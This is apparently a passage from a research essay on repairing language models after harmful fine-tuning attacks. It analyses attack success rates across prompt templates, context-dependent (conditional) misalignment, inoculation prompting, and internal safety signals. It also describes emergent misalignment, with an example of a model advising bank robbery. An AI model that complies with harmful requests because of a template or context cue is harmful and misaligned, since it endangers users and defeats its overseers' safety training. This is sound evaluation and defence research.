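The original model already has a gap of 16.9 points between SELF and RAW, which accounts for nearly all of the rebound for ROPD, SSRD and RESTA. Soft-SFT looks about as good as RESTA under SELF, but its excess under RAW is more than three times RESTA's. This makes it the clearest example in the data of a repair that succeeds under SELF but fails under another template.

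Rebound is a poor way to rank repairs. Rollback has the smallest rebound of the five but the largest excess under RAW. Its rebound is small because it fixed so little under SELF that the excess had little room to rise.

### How precise are these rates?

A test on 700 requests is a sample, and another 700 of the same kind would give a slightly different rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent questions. For ROPD under RAW it is

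$$\text{SE} = 100\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 100\sqrt{\frac{0.197 \times 0.803}{700}} \approx 1.5 \text{ points}$$

The original model's 18.6% has nearly the same error. The error of the difference between the two is $\sqrt{1.50^2 + 1.47^2} \approx 2.1$ points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 4.1 points either way. ROPD's excess of 1.1 points is well within that margin, and SSRD's 3.7 is just within it. RESTA's excess of 5.5 points is probably real, and the other two are certainly real.

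This calculation treats the two models as if they had answered different requests, when in fact they answered the same ones. If both tend to fail on the same requests, a comparison request by request is more precise. With a correlation $r$ between the models' results, Miller's formula becomes

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

With $r = 0.5$, the margin for ROPD would shrink from 4.1 points to 2.9 and SSRD's would shrink to 3.0, so SSRD's excess of 3.7 points would count as a real difference. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that controlled comparisons of this kind can detect differences several times smaller than comparisons of overall rates can. The calculation would take minutes with the individual answers, but the published rates alone aren't enough to do it.

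The margins of error may be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small. If that held here, ROPD's margin would be between 7 and 10 points, and RESTA's excess would no longer be distinguishable from noise, though those of soft-SFT and rollback still would be.

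The judge is another source of error, and its effect is harder to quantify. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and rated only 1,437 of them, about 22%, as harmful. We can't use these figures to correct Guo and colleagues' results, because the study did not test the judge they used and many of the answers came from elaborate jailbreaks that can produce garbled text. The study also found that the judges' accuracy depended on which model had written the answers, which is more worrying for a comparison of repairs.

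If the judge makes the same kinds of error at the same rates on the original and repaired models, the excess changes by a constant factor and the ranking of the repairs stays the same. If it makes more errors on one model because of that model's style, the difference will look like a difference in safety. The template could cause the same problem, since a model may write less like a chat assistant under RAW. People could check this by labelling a few hundred answers from each template.

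### Two changes at once in the main table

The paper's main table covers all three models on the SQL task. For each attack template, it includes repairs under RAW and SELF, and a repair under ATTACK only when the attack also used ATTACK. It gives each repaired model's results only under its repair template. Guo and colleagues use the table to measure the effect of the defender choosing a different template from the attacker. For example, they report that when the attack used SELF and the repair used RAW, ROPD's ASR rises to 28.3% on Llama 2 and 22.6% on Qwen2.5.

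Two things change in that comparison. The repair no longer matches the attack, and the test moves from SELF to RAW, where the original models are less safe to begin with. Subtracting the original's rate under each template separates them to some extent. Here are the results for ROPD after a SELF attack, where the excess is again a calculation from the published rates:

| Model | ASR, repair and test under SELF | ASR, repair and test under RAW | Excess, SELF | Excess, RAW |
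|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 2.4 | 28.3 | 0.7 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.9 | 22.6 | −1.4 | −7.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 5.3 | 11.6 | 2.9 | 4.9 |

On Qwen2.5, the original model's starting level explains the whole rise. The repaired model was safer under RAW than the original, which had an attack success rate of 29.6%. On Llama 2, mismatch has a real effect, but of about 9 points rather than 26.

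The same problem affects the figures for the other methods. On Llama 2, SSRD's ASR rises 43.2 points, from 3.1% to 46.3%, when the defender switches from SELF to RAW. The original model's gap between the two templates accounts for 16.9 of those points, leaving 26.3. That is still a bad result, and it supports the paper's general point that the older methods depend heavily on the template. But the paper's abstract says mismatch reduces their effectiveness by more than 30%, and that figure partly reflects how unsafe RAW is.

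Combining the paper's two tables gives a cleaner comparison. Both include Llama 2 models that the attacker trained under SELF and that Guo and colleagues tested under RAW. These models differ only in the repair template.

| Method | ASR under RAW after a SELF repair | ASR under RAW after a RAW repair |
|---|---|---|
| ROPD | 19.7 | 28.3 |
| SSRD | 22.3 | 46.3 |
| RESTA | 24.1 | 53.1 |
| Soft-SFT | 36.4 | 49.9 |
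| Rollback | 42.3 | 28.9 |

When tested under RAW, models repaired under RAW did worse than models repaired under SELF for four of the five methods, by as much as 29 points for RESTA. For rollback, the models repaired under RAW did better.

This is good evidence that the choice of repair template matters, independently of the test template, but it doesn't show why. The SELF repairs may have worked better because they matched the attack, as Guo and colleagues believe. Or SELF may be the better format to repair in, because the original model refuses more reliably there and so provides better examples for the repair. To tell these explanations apart, we would need the same comparison for an attack under RAW.

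### How much of the added harm did ROPD remove?

Excess ASR measures what remains of the attack. It is also useful to know how much the repair took away, since some attacks add more harm than others. The *share repaired* is

$$\text{share repaired} = \frac{\text{ASR}(M_{\text{attacked}}, T) - \text{ASR}(M_{\text{repaired}}, T)}{\text{ASR}(M_{\text{attacked}}, T) - \text{ASR}(M_{\text{original}}, T)}$$

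with the same test template throughout. A share of 100% means that the repaired model is as safe as the original, and 0% means that the repair did nothing. Judge errors that occur at constant rates cancel out of this ratio. The paper doesn't report it, so all the shares here are calculations from its tables.

Guo and colleagues tested one attacked model under two templates, a Llama 2 that the attacker trained under RAW. It had an ASR of 62.7% under RAW and 26.6% under SELF, so a little over half of the added harm carried over to a format that the attacker never used. The SQL skill carried over almost completely, with scores of 60.3% and 60.0%. After a ROPD repair, also under RAW, the rates were 20.1% and 2.4%. The share repaired under RAW is

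$$\frac{62.7 - 20.1}{62.7 - 18.6} = \frac{42.6}{44.1} \approx 97\%$$

and under SELF it is

$$\frac{26.6 - 2.4}{26.6 - 1.7} = \frac{24.2}{24.9} \approx 97\%$$

In this case the repair held equally well in the format the defender had used and the one they had not. This is some of the paper's best evidence for ROPD, and it fits poorly with the claim that today's repairs hold only under one prompt.

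The result is very different when the attacker trains under SELF and the defender repairs under RAW. Tested under SELF, the attacked model had an ASR of 62.1% and the repaired one 35.6%, so the share repaired is only $(62.1 - 35.6)/(62.1 - 1.7) \approx 44\%$. If a firm repaired its model under a bare template and then deployed it in the ordinary chat format, the model would answer over a third of harmful requests, even if nobody tampered with the prompt.

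The figure also shows that the main table can understate a mismatch as well as overstate it. For the same attack and repair, the main table gives the ASR under RAW, where the excess is 9.7 points, but the excess is 33.9 points under SELF, the format the attacker used.

#### More data

Guo and colleagues repeated this repair with different amounts of data. The table gives the ASR under SELF after an attack under SELF, with the share repaired in brackets.

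| Examples | Harmful requests among them | Repair under SELF | Repair under RAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 256 | 17.6 (74%) | 41.6 (34%) |
| 1,500 | 250 | 2.4 (99%) | 35.6 (44%) |
| 3,250 | 750 | 9.3 (87%) | 32.9 (48%) |
| 6,500 | 1,500 | 1.8 (100%) | 26.0 (60%) |

They conclude that more data can't fix a mismatched repair, and that mismatch is a "template-level problem, not a data-budget one". The results support a weaker claim, because the ASR after a RAW repair fell with every increase in data and was still falling at the largest amount tested. Going from 1,500 examples to 6,500 lowered it by 9.6 points. If each further increase by the same factor lowered it by another 9.6 points, it would reach the original model's level at roughly 260,000 examples. An extrapolation this long is very crude, but it suggests that adding data would be an inefficient remedy when the defender could change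 the template with no extra effort.

The matched repairs are harder to interpret. The paper attributes the drop from 17.6% to 2.4% to having enough data, but the larger set contained six fewer harmful requests than the smaller one, and all of its additional examples were SQL. Perhaps the model needed more training steps, or the SQL examples made training more stable.

#### Related evidence from harmless training

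Training in a plain format has also had less effect on chat behaviour when no attack was involved. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled larger models into smaller ones on harmless instructions, either in the chat template or without its markers, and tested all of them in the chat template. On the SORRY-Bench benchmark, the small Gemma 2 model's ASR rose from 16.0% to 51.4% after training in the chat template, but only to 19.2% after training without it. If plain-format training affects chat behaviour less, a RAW attack should do less damage under SELF, and a RAW repair should undo less damage there.

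In Budathoki and colleagues' results for Gemma, using the chat template for the student alone raised the ASR by 2.3 points, using it for the teacher alone raised it by 0.9, and using it for both raised it by 35.3. Most of the increase seems to come from the combination, although they conclude that the student's template matters most and the teacher's much less. In ROPD the student and both teachers always share the repair template, so we can't tell from these results whose template matters there.

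#### Where the measure breaks down

The share repaired becomes meaningless when the original model is nearly as harmful as the attacked one. Under the ATTACK template, the original Gemma 2 had an ASR of 49.9% and the attacked model had 63.1%. A ROPD repair under the same template lowered the ASR to 9.3%, which makes the share repaired over 400%.

That result is puzzling because ROPD is supposed to teach the student to respond to harmful requests as the original model does, and here the original complied with half of them. Rollback, which copies the original's weights, ended at 50.6%, about as expected. ROPD must have done something besides copy the original's refusal rate. In its training data, the text after the harmful requests may have contained refusals, which would have favoured refusing however the teacher began its reply.

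### What is missing from the comparison

The most important missing figure is the attacked model's ASR under RAW when the attack used SELF. Without it, we can't calculate how much of the added harm each repair removed for any of the RAW results in the cross-template table. If the SELF attack raised ASR under RAW by about 25 points, as much as the RAW attack raised it under SELF, the attacked model would have an ASR of about 43.5% under RAW. ROPD, at 19.7%, would then have removed 96% of the added harm, and rollback, at 42.3%, about 5%. If the attacked model's ASR was actually below 42.3%, rollback made the model worse.

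This is plausible because rollback made the model more harmful in another case. When the attack, repair and test all used the ATTACK template on Llama 2, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 65.0% before rollback to 87.0% after it. The paper calls this a rebound, although the repair and test templates were the same.

The tables also lack a RAW test of models that the attacker trained under RAW and the defender repaired under SELF. Guo and colleagues advise defenders to repair under SELF because ROPD then gets a low ASR whichever template the attacker used. On Llama 2, the ASR was between 2.1% and 2.4%, measured under SELF. An attacker who used RAW for the harmful training would presumably also use it to elicit harmful answers, so defenders most need the ASR for that combination. The advice is still sensible given the available results, because the RAW repair failed so badly against the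 SELF attack.

Another useful control would be a model trained only on SQL. Budathoki and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, so some of the excess ASR may come from learning the SQL task. Yang and colleagues saw no such effect when they trained Llama 2 on clean SQL data, but they did not report results for several templates.

#### Repeated runs

Each figure in the tables is a single number without error bars. The margins calculated above account for the choice of test requests but not for the randomness of training. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned small models five times each, changing only the random seed (*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, 2025). In the most extreme case, the rate of harmful answers was 73% with one seed and 82% with another. A spread of nine points would be larger than the differences between ROPD,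 SSRD and RESTA under RAW.

A defence that held in its original tests can also fail when the same attack is run with a different random seed. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) reran published attacks on two safeguards that are meant to survive fine-tuning. The original papers' results fell within the range they found across five seeds, but the most successful runs largely broke both safeguards. Those runs matter more for security than the average does, because an attacker can try several times and keep the best attempt.

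A model's answers to the same request can also vary if the software picks tokens at random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that judging each request by a single answer misclassifies 7.6% of requests, and recommends using at least three answers. Generating the extra answers takes less compute than retraining the models.

#### More formats, and more system prompts

RAW, SELF and ATTACK differ in their markers and possibly in their system prompts, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. A test of what a user could do by editing the system prompt would keep the chat template fixed and compare several system prompts: none, the default, a few ordinary business instructions, and some that encourage unsafe behavior. The original and attacked models would need the same tests. Lyu and colleagues found that a safety prompt had a far larger effect than the template on Mistral,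 so the results could differ a lot between models.

Testing a plain format as well as the chat template isn't a sufficient rule either, because the failure can appear under the chat template. One of the safeguards that Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined was supposed to remove a model's knowledge about biological weapons. On multiple-choice questions in a plain format, the model scored about 25%, the score expected from guessing. In the chat template, it scored over 45%. The format may not account for the whole difference, because the model now replied in free text and the researchers had to change how they extracted its answers. With a later version of the safeguard, the score no longer jumped, but the model often gave nonsensical answers to harmless biology questions.

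### Two meanings of "robustness boundary"

Guo and colleagues use the phrase "robustness boundary" in two conflicting ways. Their introduction lists the "lack of a robustness boundary" as a weakness of existing repairs, so a boundary is something a repair should have, presumably a known range of prompts within which the model stays safe. Later, they say the cross-template results mark "an intrinsic robustness boundary of realignment", where the boundary is a limit on every repair, including their own.

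The second use is also too strong for the evidence. If the limit were intrinsic to realignment, we would expect it to appear only after a repair, but in ROPD's case nearly all of it was already present in the original model, before the attack.

The phrase would be more useful with a testable definition. It could mean the set of templates under which a repaired model's ASR stays within some margin of the original's. With a margin of five points, ROPD and SSRD are inside the boundary under all three templates on Llama 2, although the interval for SSRD under RAW extends well past it. RESTA is slightly outside under RAW, soft-SFT is far outside under RAW and at the limit under ATTACK, and rollback is outside under both RAW and SELF. A defender could set a stricter margin, and would have to add the templates and system prompts that users could send to the deployed model.

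## Why fine-tuning ties behaviour to a prompt

How well a repair holds under other templates depends on how far its training generalizes beyond the template it used. Fine-tuning data pair each prompt with the right response but don't identify which part of the prompt makes that response right. If every example uses the same template, the model may learn to rely on the template as well as the request. Experiments show that this happens, but explanations of why rest more on inference.

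### The template is part of every update

The fine-tuning loss covers only the format of the training data, so any change in behaviour under other templates is a side effect. A simplified model with a single layer gives an idea of how large that side effect could be. The layer turns a hidden state $h$ into an output $hW$. Let $g$ be the direction in which the output should move to make the training response more probable, and $\eta$ the size of the training step. One step of ordinary gradient descent adds $\eta h^\top g$ to the weights. If the same request under another template has the hidden state $h'$, its output changes by

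$$h' \Delta W = \eta\,(h' \cdot h)\,g$$

so the training carries over in proportion to the overlap $h' \cdot h$ between the two states.

Suppose a state has three components, one for the request and one for each of two templates. If the request contributes 1 and the template contributes 2, the states are $(1, 2, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 2)$. The first state's overlap with itself is 5 and its overlap with the second is 1, so 20% of the change carries over to the second template. If the request contributes 2 and the template contributes 1, the overlaps are 5 and 4, so 80% carries over.

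*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar linear argument to explain why training in one context changes behaviour in another. A real model has many layers, and its hidden states change during training, so the sketch can't predict actual rates. But it does suggest that the effect of changing the template depends on how differently the model represents the two prompts.

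### School mathematics under five templates

The classic demonstration used no harmful training data. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, separately under each of five prompt templates, then tested every resulting model under all five. Two templates, a minimal one and a longer one from the Alpaca project, had no chat markers. The other three were the plain chat template, the Alpaca text inside chat markers, and the chat template with Meta's recommended safety prompt.

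The table shows the ASR on DirectHarm4, the same 400 harmful requests as before, for the three test templates with chat markers. Each rate after fine-tuning is an average of three training runs. Bold marks cases where the training and test templates match.

| Training template | Test: chat | Test: chat + Alpaca | Test: chat + safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.75 | 4.75 | 0.00 |
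| Minimal | 7.83 | 9.42 | 0.42 |
| Alpaca | 4.92 | 11.00 | 0.08 |
| Chat | **11.00** | 20.50 | 1.08 |
| Chat + Alpaca | 8.08 | **46.42** | 1.00 |
| Chat + safety prompt | 6.83 | 18.92 | **18.08** |

Each column uses one test template, so comparing models within a column isn't distorted by some templates being less safe to begin with. In every column, the model trained with that template has the highest ASR.

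When two templates differ only in their chat markers, most of the added harm carries over from one to the other. Tested under the minimal template, the original model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 11.75%. Training under that template raised it to 40.08%, and training under the plain chat template raised it to 34.08%, about 79% as large an increase. When the model was trained under the minimal template and tested under the chat template, the corresponding figure was about 62%.

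This helps estimate the most important figure missing from Guo and colleagues' results, the ASR under RAW of the Llama 2 model attacked under SELF. If 79% of the added harm carried over there too, the ASR would have been about 53%, and rollback would have removed about a third of the added harm under RAW. The earlier guess of a 43.5% ASR implied that rollback removed only about 5%. Harm may carry over differently when the training data is deliberately harmful rather than mathematics problems, so 53% is only a second guess.

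The difference is much larger with the safety prompt. Training with it raised the ASR in that format from zero to 18.08%, while training on the plain chat template raised it to only 1.08%. The safety prompt had made the original model safer, but after training with it, the ASR fell to 6.83% when Lyu and colleagues removed the prompt. The standard deviations across runs were 2.49 and 0.24 points, so the 11-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

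During fine-tuning, the safety prompt appeared only before mathematics problems, each followed by a helpful answer. A plausible explanation for the reversal is that the model learned to treat the prompt as a sign that an answer should follow. The experiment shows the reversal but does not establish that this caused it.

The effect also appeared with related prompts, so it didn't depend on Meta's exact wording. Lyu and colleagues tested their models with Self-Reminder, a template that places safety reminders before and after the request. The attack success rate was 6.92% for the model trained with Meta's safety prompt and 0.17% for the one trained with the plain chat template.

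Results for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo were mixed. When tested with the safety prompt, the model fine-tuned with that prompt had an ASR of 27%, compared with 4.5% for the model fine-tuned with the plain chat template. This agrees with the Llama 2 results. But when tested with the plain chat template, the model fine-tuned with that template had the lowest ASR of the three fine-tuned models, 22.75%, which was below the original model's 27.25%. The model fine-tuned with the safety prompt had a higher ASR without the prompt (36.25%) than with it. Using the same format for training and testing therefore does not always make a model less safe, but training with the safety prompt made that prompt less effective in both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2.

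### "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing"

Lyu and colleagues used this result to advise developers who fine-tune on harmless data to train without a safety prompt, then deploy with one. They call this Pure Tuning, Safe Testing (PTST). For Llama 2, PTST reduced the ASR from 18.08% to 1.08% and the mathematics score from 33.5% to 30.0%. Before fine-tuning, the model scored only 6.5% with the safety prompt, so most of the new skill survives the change of prompt. Shorter training without PTST could not match this, because both the mathematics score and the ASR generally rose as training went on. PTST kept the ASR low throughout.

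PTST makes safety depend on the prompt by design. The same weights have an attack success rate of 1.08% with the safety prompt and 11% without it. The 11% rate is four times the original model's, so fine-tuning weakened the model, and the safety prompt offsets most of that damage when the model is used. An acceptance test that includes the prompt is therefore accurate only for deployments that always include it.

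This is reasonable under Lyu and colleagues' assumptions that the developer fixes the template and an attacker can only type requests into it. It is poor protection for a model that people can download, or for a service whose customers write their own system prompts.

Unlike the repairs in the earlier sections, PTST leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged. Lyu and colleagues suggest that models can combine a skill from one template with the safety instructions in another, but write that the mechanisms are "not yet well understood". In a later comparison, Anthropic found PTST less effective than inoculation prompting, which changes the prompt during training.

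### When the context predicts the answer

A *spurious correlation* is a link that holds in the training data but not in general. For example, an image classifier that has only seen cows on grass may learn to recognise grass instead of cows. *ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) argues that the same thing happens in *conditional misalignment*, where a model misbehaves only if the prompt contains certain cues. The paper divides a prompt into the situation the user describes and the request itself. If a situation occurs only with bad answers in the training data, the model can predict a bad answer from the situation and ignore the request.

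Take an invented dataset of 1,000 examples:

| | User mentions | User asks | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 examples | A vegetable garden | How often to water it | Bad |
| 500 examples | Nothing | How to boil an egg | Good |
| New prompt | A vegetable garden | How to boil an egg | ? |

Two rules fit all 1,000 examples: to give bad answers to questions about gardening, or to give them to anyone who mentions a garden. The rules lead to different behaviour on the new prompt, and the data provides no basis for choosing between them.

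A very simple model shows what training might do. Let $c$ be $+1$ if the user mentions a garden and $-1$ otherwise, and let $r$ be $+1$ if the question is about gardening and $-1$ otherwise. The model computes a score and turns it into the probability of a bad answer:

$$s = w_c c + w_r r, \qquad P(\text{bad}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

Both weights start at zero. In every training example $c$ equals $r$, so each update changes the two weights by the same amount. Suppose training stops when the model gives the expected answer a probability of 99%. The score for a gardening example is then $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$, so each weight is about 2.3. With the new prompt, the score is $2.3 - 2.3 = 0$, so the model has a 50% chance of giving bad advice about boiling an egg.

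The result is worse if the context is easier to detect than the type of request. Let $c$ be $+2$ or $-2$ instead, to double the strength of the context signal. Every update now changes $w_c$ twice as much as $w_r$. At the same stopping point, $w_c \approx 1.84$ and $w_r \approx 0.92$, so the new prompt scores 2.76 and the chance of a bad answer is 94%.

Adding more examples like the second row would not help, because none of them pairs the garden with a good answer. Adding examples that do would stop the behaviour from depending on the context. With a weight of zero on the context and 4.6 on the request, the model would fit all three kinds of example, while the weights from either calculation above would fail on the new kind. Mai and Kaczér base their remedy on adding such examples.

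They also argue that the context is the simpler feature in real fine-tuning data, and cite earlier work on how neural networks tend to learn simple features over complex ones. This seems likely when the context is a fixed template, because the string is the same every time, but they did not measure it directly.

#### Evidence from mixed safety data

One of Lyu and colleagues' experiments fits the argument, although they ran it for another purpose. They added 2,483 harmful requests with safe responses to the mathematics data. When they trained and tested under the plain chat template, this cut the attack success rate (ASR) on DirectHarm4 from 11% to 0.25%. They also tested 100 requests that begin like a school mathematics problem and end by asking for something harmful. The ASR on these was 4% for the original model, 22% after the mathematics training, and still 14% when the training included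 the safety examples.

The safety examples were mostly short, direct commands. In the training data, a prompt that opened like a mathematics problem still always led to a helpful answer, as in the invented dataset. The evidence is limited to a single training run and 100 requests, all variations on one harmful task.

Bakman and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned four small models on advice that was appropriate in its own context. For example, they trained models to recommend keeping and sharing research data. The models then gave similar advice about people's private data, and the rate of misaligned answers to privacy questions rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. General safety data did not reliably lower that rate, even with four times as many safety examples as training examples, but as few as 50 good answers to privacy questions reduced it substantially.

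It is less clear whether a cue with no relevant meaning is enough. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) reports that a fixed, arbitrary prompt used throughout training can keep a learned trait from appearing when that prompt is absent. But Anthropic found that irrelevant changes to the training prompt had a much smaller effect than a prompt that explicitly requested the unwanted behaviour. These findings can both be true if arbitrary cues have a weak effect. A chat template falls between an arbitrary cue and a meaningful one, because its markers have no everyday meaning but the model has seen them throughout its chat training.

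#### An attack followed by a repair

The argument applies directly to a repair that uses a different template from the attack. Suppose the attacker uses SELF and the defender uses RAW. The model then learns to comply with harmful requests under SELF and refuse them under RAW, which is consistent with both sets of examples. If the defender also uses SELF, the repair examples contradict the attack examples on the same kind of prompt, and the template no longer distinguishes the two sets.

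This fits the ROPD results for Llama 2 after an attack under SELF. Measured under SELF, the share repaired was 99% when the repair also used SELF and 44% when it used RAW. Some of the RAW repair evidently carried over to SELF, since the share would have been close to zero if the model had fully adopted the rule based on format.

The comparison with the invented dataset is also imperfect because the repair comes after the attack. The model never sees the attack data during the repair, so nothing forces it to find a rule that fits both the attack and the repair data. The correlation explains why a repair can leave the attack in place under another template. How much of the attack remains probably depends on how similarly the model represents the two templates, as in the single-layer sketch.

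### Internal states as predictors

If carryover depends on the model's internal representation of a prompt, that representation should predict which prompts bring a trained behaviour back. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues tested this prediction on Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion weights (*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, 2026).

The researchers fine-tuned each model separately on five sets of bad advice, covering medicine, finance, extreme sports, law and security. This training can cause *emergent misalignment*, which is broad misbehaviour on questions unrelated to the training data. To suppress it, they placed an *inoculation prompt* before every training example. An inoculation prompt is a system prompt that calls for or permits the bad behaviour during training, so that the model does not show it by default. Their prompt described the assistant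 as malicious.

Kwon and colleagues then tested the models on unrelated questions under many other system prompts. Some openly asked for bad advice, some described a persona or a subject area, and some asked the model to be helpful and honest. The researchers took 50 answers to each question and used a judge model to label the misaligned ones. In the smaller model, an average of 1.2% of answers were misaligned under an empty system prompt and 48.1% under the inoculation prompt. The rate varied widely across the other prompts, and the researchers aimed to predict that variation.

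Their main predictor uses the hidden state of the last token before the reply. Let $h(q, t)$ be that state for question $q$ under system prompt $t$, and let $\mu$ be the average state over all the training examples, including their inoculation prompt. The similarity of prompt $t$ to the training context is

$$a_t = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \cos\big(h(q,t),\, \mu\big)$$

where $Q$ is a set of questions that they did not use to measure behaviour. Averaging over questions reduces the influence of any one question's subject. For comparison, they used a separate text-embedding model to measure how similar each prompt's wording and meaning were to those of the inoculation prompt.

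They compared the predictors by rank correlation, which is 1 if a predictor ranks the prompts in the same order as the measured behaviour does, around 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Behaviour | Model | Similarity of internal states | Similarity of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misaligned answers | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
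| Capital letters | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The last two rows come from a control experiment with a harmless behaviour. The training responses were in a language other than English and entirely in capital letters, and the inoculation prompt told the model to capitalise. Kwon and colleagues then tried 400 new questions with prompts that asked for capitals, asked for announcements or formal speech, or forbade capitals.

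Text similarity failed completely here, probably because an instruction to avoid capitals uses nearly the same words as an instruction to use them. The model's internal states differed between the two instructions. Test prompts chosen only because their wording resembles the training prompt may therefore not be the ones most likely to bring the behaviour back.

The evidence is correlational, as Kwon and colleagues note, so a third factor could both make the internal states similar and cause the behaviour. The wording of the prompts is an obvious candidate, because some of them ask for bad advice outright. Those prompts may produce bad advice in any model, trained or not, while also putting the model in a state like the one it had during training. The correlations also use each prompt's raw rate of misaligned answers. Subtracting the original model's rate under the same prompt would help,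 as it would for the rebound in the previous section.

The choice of layer also favours the internal states, because Kwon and colleagues used the layer with the highest correlation, while the text comparison had no similar setting to adjust. For capital letters, the best layer in both models was close to the output, where the hidden state has nearly become a prediction of the next token. Its similarity to the training states may therefore come close to measuring capitalisation directly. This is less of a concern for misaligned answers, for which middle layers worked best.

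#### Changing the states directly

Bakman and colleagues ran the kind of intervention that Kwon and colleagues lacked, though they studied contexts in users' questions rather than system prompts. They measured the average shift that fine-tuning caused in the hidden states for the training questions, then added it to the original model's hidden states on questions from the sensitive context, such as those about private data. The model, which had not been fine-tuned, gave significantly more misaligned answers than it did when they added a random vector.

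A second experiment made the two contexts less similar inside the model by subtracting a multiple of the sensitive questions' average hidden state from the hidden states during fine-tuning on the training questions. This substantially reduced misalignment in most cases. But the models also learned the training data slightly less well, so part of the improvement may come from weaker learning in general. Loss started at 3.99 and fell to 1.32, compared with 0.94 without the subtraction.

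Together, the two studies are fairly good evidence that behaviour carries over between prompts that the model represents similarly. Neither tested a repaired model or a change of chat template, so applying the idea to a rebound from SELF to RAW is an inference. Researchers could test it by comparing the model's hidden states for the same requests under the two templates.

### The tokens before the reply

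The chat template may also matter because of how the developers first trained the models. The original models were already less safe under RAW than under SELF, and that gap must come from this initial training.

Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, studied where safety decisions happen inside six chat models, including Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B-it. They divided the prompt into the user's instruction and the template tokens that separate it from the reply, which usually include a header marking the assistant's turn. Because a model processes text from left to right, these tokens can carry information about the whole request.

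For each harmful request, they chose a harmless one with the same number of tokens and ran the model on both. They then replaced some of the internal information from the harmful request with the corresponding information from the harmless one. In one version, they replaced the information carried from the instruction by the model's attention heads, the parts that pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. In the other, they replaced the information the heads carried from the template tokens. A simple classifier on the final hidden state estimated whether the model was about to comply.

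Replacing the information at the template tokens in a few heads moved the models strongly towards compliance. Replacing it at the instruction had little effect, and in most of the models this difference remained large regardless of the number of heads changed. By the time the reply starts, these models therefore rely mainly on a summary of the request held at the template tokens. The evidence is causal, but it concerns an estimate of the model's initial decision rather than full replies. With shallow alignment, that decision largely determines the rest of the reply.

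*Any-Depth Alignment* also supports this explanation, as it found clearer signs of harm at the header tokens than in the reply itself. A simple classifier told harmful conversations from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy across several families of models, using a single hidden state from header tokens inserted at various points in a reply. The word "assistant" in the header often gave the clearest signal, and an ordinary line break gave a much weaker one.

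The signal also survived fine-tuning on harmful data. A check based on it still stopped about 90% of harmful replies in Gemma 2 and nearly all of them in Llama 2. An attacked model may therefore still detect harmful requests internally, even though it no longer refuses them. If so, a repair would mainly need to restore the link between detection and refusal.

However, in plots of Llama 3.1's hidden states, harmful and harmless cases overlapped immediately after the prompt. They separated clearly only when the researchers inserted the header further into the reply. A refusal normally starts immediately after the prompt, so the high accuracy partly describes a stage after the model decides whether to refuse. Leong and colleagues' experiment is better evidence about the decision itself.

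#### Why minimal templates may be less safe

These findings may explain the gap between RAW and SELF. A model trained to refuse in the chat format may have learned to collect evidence of harm at the chat markers and to begin its refusals from there. A minimal template replaces the markers with ordinary text such as "Answer:". The model can still collect information about the request in that text, but its safety training did less to teach it to do so.

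This would also mean that a repair under SELF mainly restores the link between the chat markers and refusal, so it would lose some of its effect when the markers are missing. A repair under RAW would have to link refusal to tokens that were never strongly linked to it, and might leave the attacked behaviour at the chat markers largely intact. Both predictions agree with the Llama 2 results.

All of this is inference, because neither Leong and colleagues nor *Any-Depth Alignment* compared the chat template with a minimal one. Another possible explanation is that a minimal template makes the model behave more like the raw pre-trained model, which seldom refuses, because "Question:" and "Answer:" usually come before an actual answer in ordinary text. Reliance on the template tokens also doesn't predict how the size of the gap varies between models. In Guo and colleagues' tests of the original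 models, the gap was 16.9 points for Llama 2 but only 4.3 for Gemma 2, although Leong and colleagues found that both rely on those tokens.

A direct test would add only the assistant header to the minimal template. If the ASR then fell most of the way to its level under the full chat template, the missing header would account for most of the gap. If the ASR hardly changed, the cause would have to be something else about the minimal format.

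## Misbehaviour that returns after further training

Besides making a model comply with harmful requests, fine-tuning can make it misbehave in ways nobody asked for. Further training seems to remove almost all of this unrequested misbehaviour, but some of it returns when the prompt resembles the fine-tuning data that caused it.

Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects has the same effect. In one example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025),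 a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance recommended robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

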